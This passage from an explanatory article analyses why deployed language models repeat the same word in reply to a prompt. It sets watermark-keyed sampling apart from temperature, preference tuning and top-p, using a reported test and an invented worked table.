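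Replies match in 92% of pairs after the same sequence and 33% after different ones. Shuffling the 100 answers among the sequences would lower the first rate to about 35%, so chance cannot explain the pattern. The formula gives 0.88, so the sampler closes 88% of the gap between the 33% rate and complete agreement. Adding text of different lengths before the same sequences does not change the favoured words, which is evidence against a fixed seed.

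A keyed sampler causes most of the repetition. The model's own probability for "lantern" is closer to 45% than 100%, and the original twenty answers gave little more information than one independent draw. The 45% estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with five for 100 independent replies. The error is larger because replies after the same sequence are nearly identical, so it depends mainly on the 20 sequences.

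The test doesn't show why the model chooses "lantern" 45% of the time, far more often than it would if it chose evenly among English words. That preference must come from training or from some other serving setting. If all 100 replies had been "lantern", the test would have pointed to a collapsed distribution, and the watermark could have added little repetition.

### What outsiders cannot separate

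For a closed model, outsiders can usually tell whether the word depends on the keyed context, but not how the underlying distribution arose. Without the base model, they can't tell whether a favourite word came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Without the intermediate versions, they can't tell how much SFT, preference tuning and later reinforcement learning each contributed. Without the training data, they can't tell whether models give the same answers because of copied machine-written text or similar human text.

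The effects of training and temperature can also be impossible to separate. If tuning squares every next-token probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, the tuned model at temperature 1 gives each answer with exactly the same probability as the untuned model at temperature 0.5. If the provider fixes the temperature and hides the probabilities, a user can't tell the two apart, however many replies to "Pick a word" they collect. Getting varied answers when repeating another prompt rules out greedy decoding on that connection, but not a moderately low temperature.

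Parikh acknowledges this limit for the most conformist models in the census. Their scores describe the models as served and do not separate the effects of training from those of the provider's sampling and reasoning settings. Hidden system prompts are another possible cause.

Several causes can also act together. In the following invented calculation, two companies' models start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same three words. Preference tuning raises these to the fourth power, top-p sampling at 0.95 removes the least likely word, and each company then adds a Gumbel-max watermark with its own key. Every conversation starts from the same context.

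| After this step | One model matches itself | The two models match |
|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | 38% | 38% |
| Preference tuning | 76% | 76% |
| Top-p cut-off | 80% | 80% |
| Watermarks with separate keys | 100% | 80% on average over keys |

The watermark adds 20 percentage points of repetition here, but it would have added 62 on the starting preferences alone. If the companies undid the tuning and kept the watermarks, the average match rate between the two models would fall from 80% to 38%, but each model would still repeat itself every time. A tester who measured only repetition would miss that fall and might conclude that tuning had no effect, so each test should record both how often a model matches itself and how often it matches the others.
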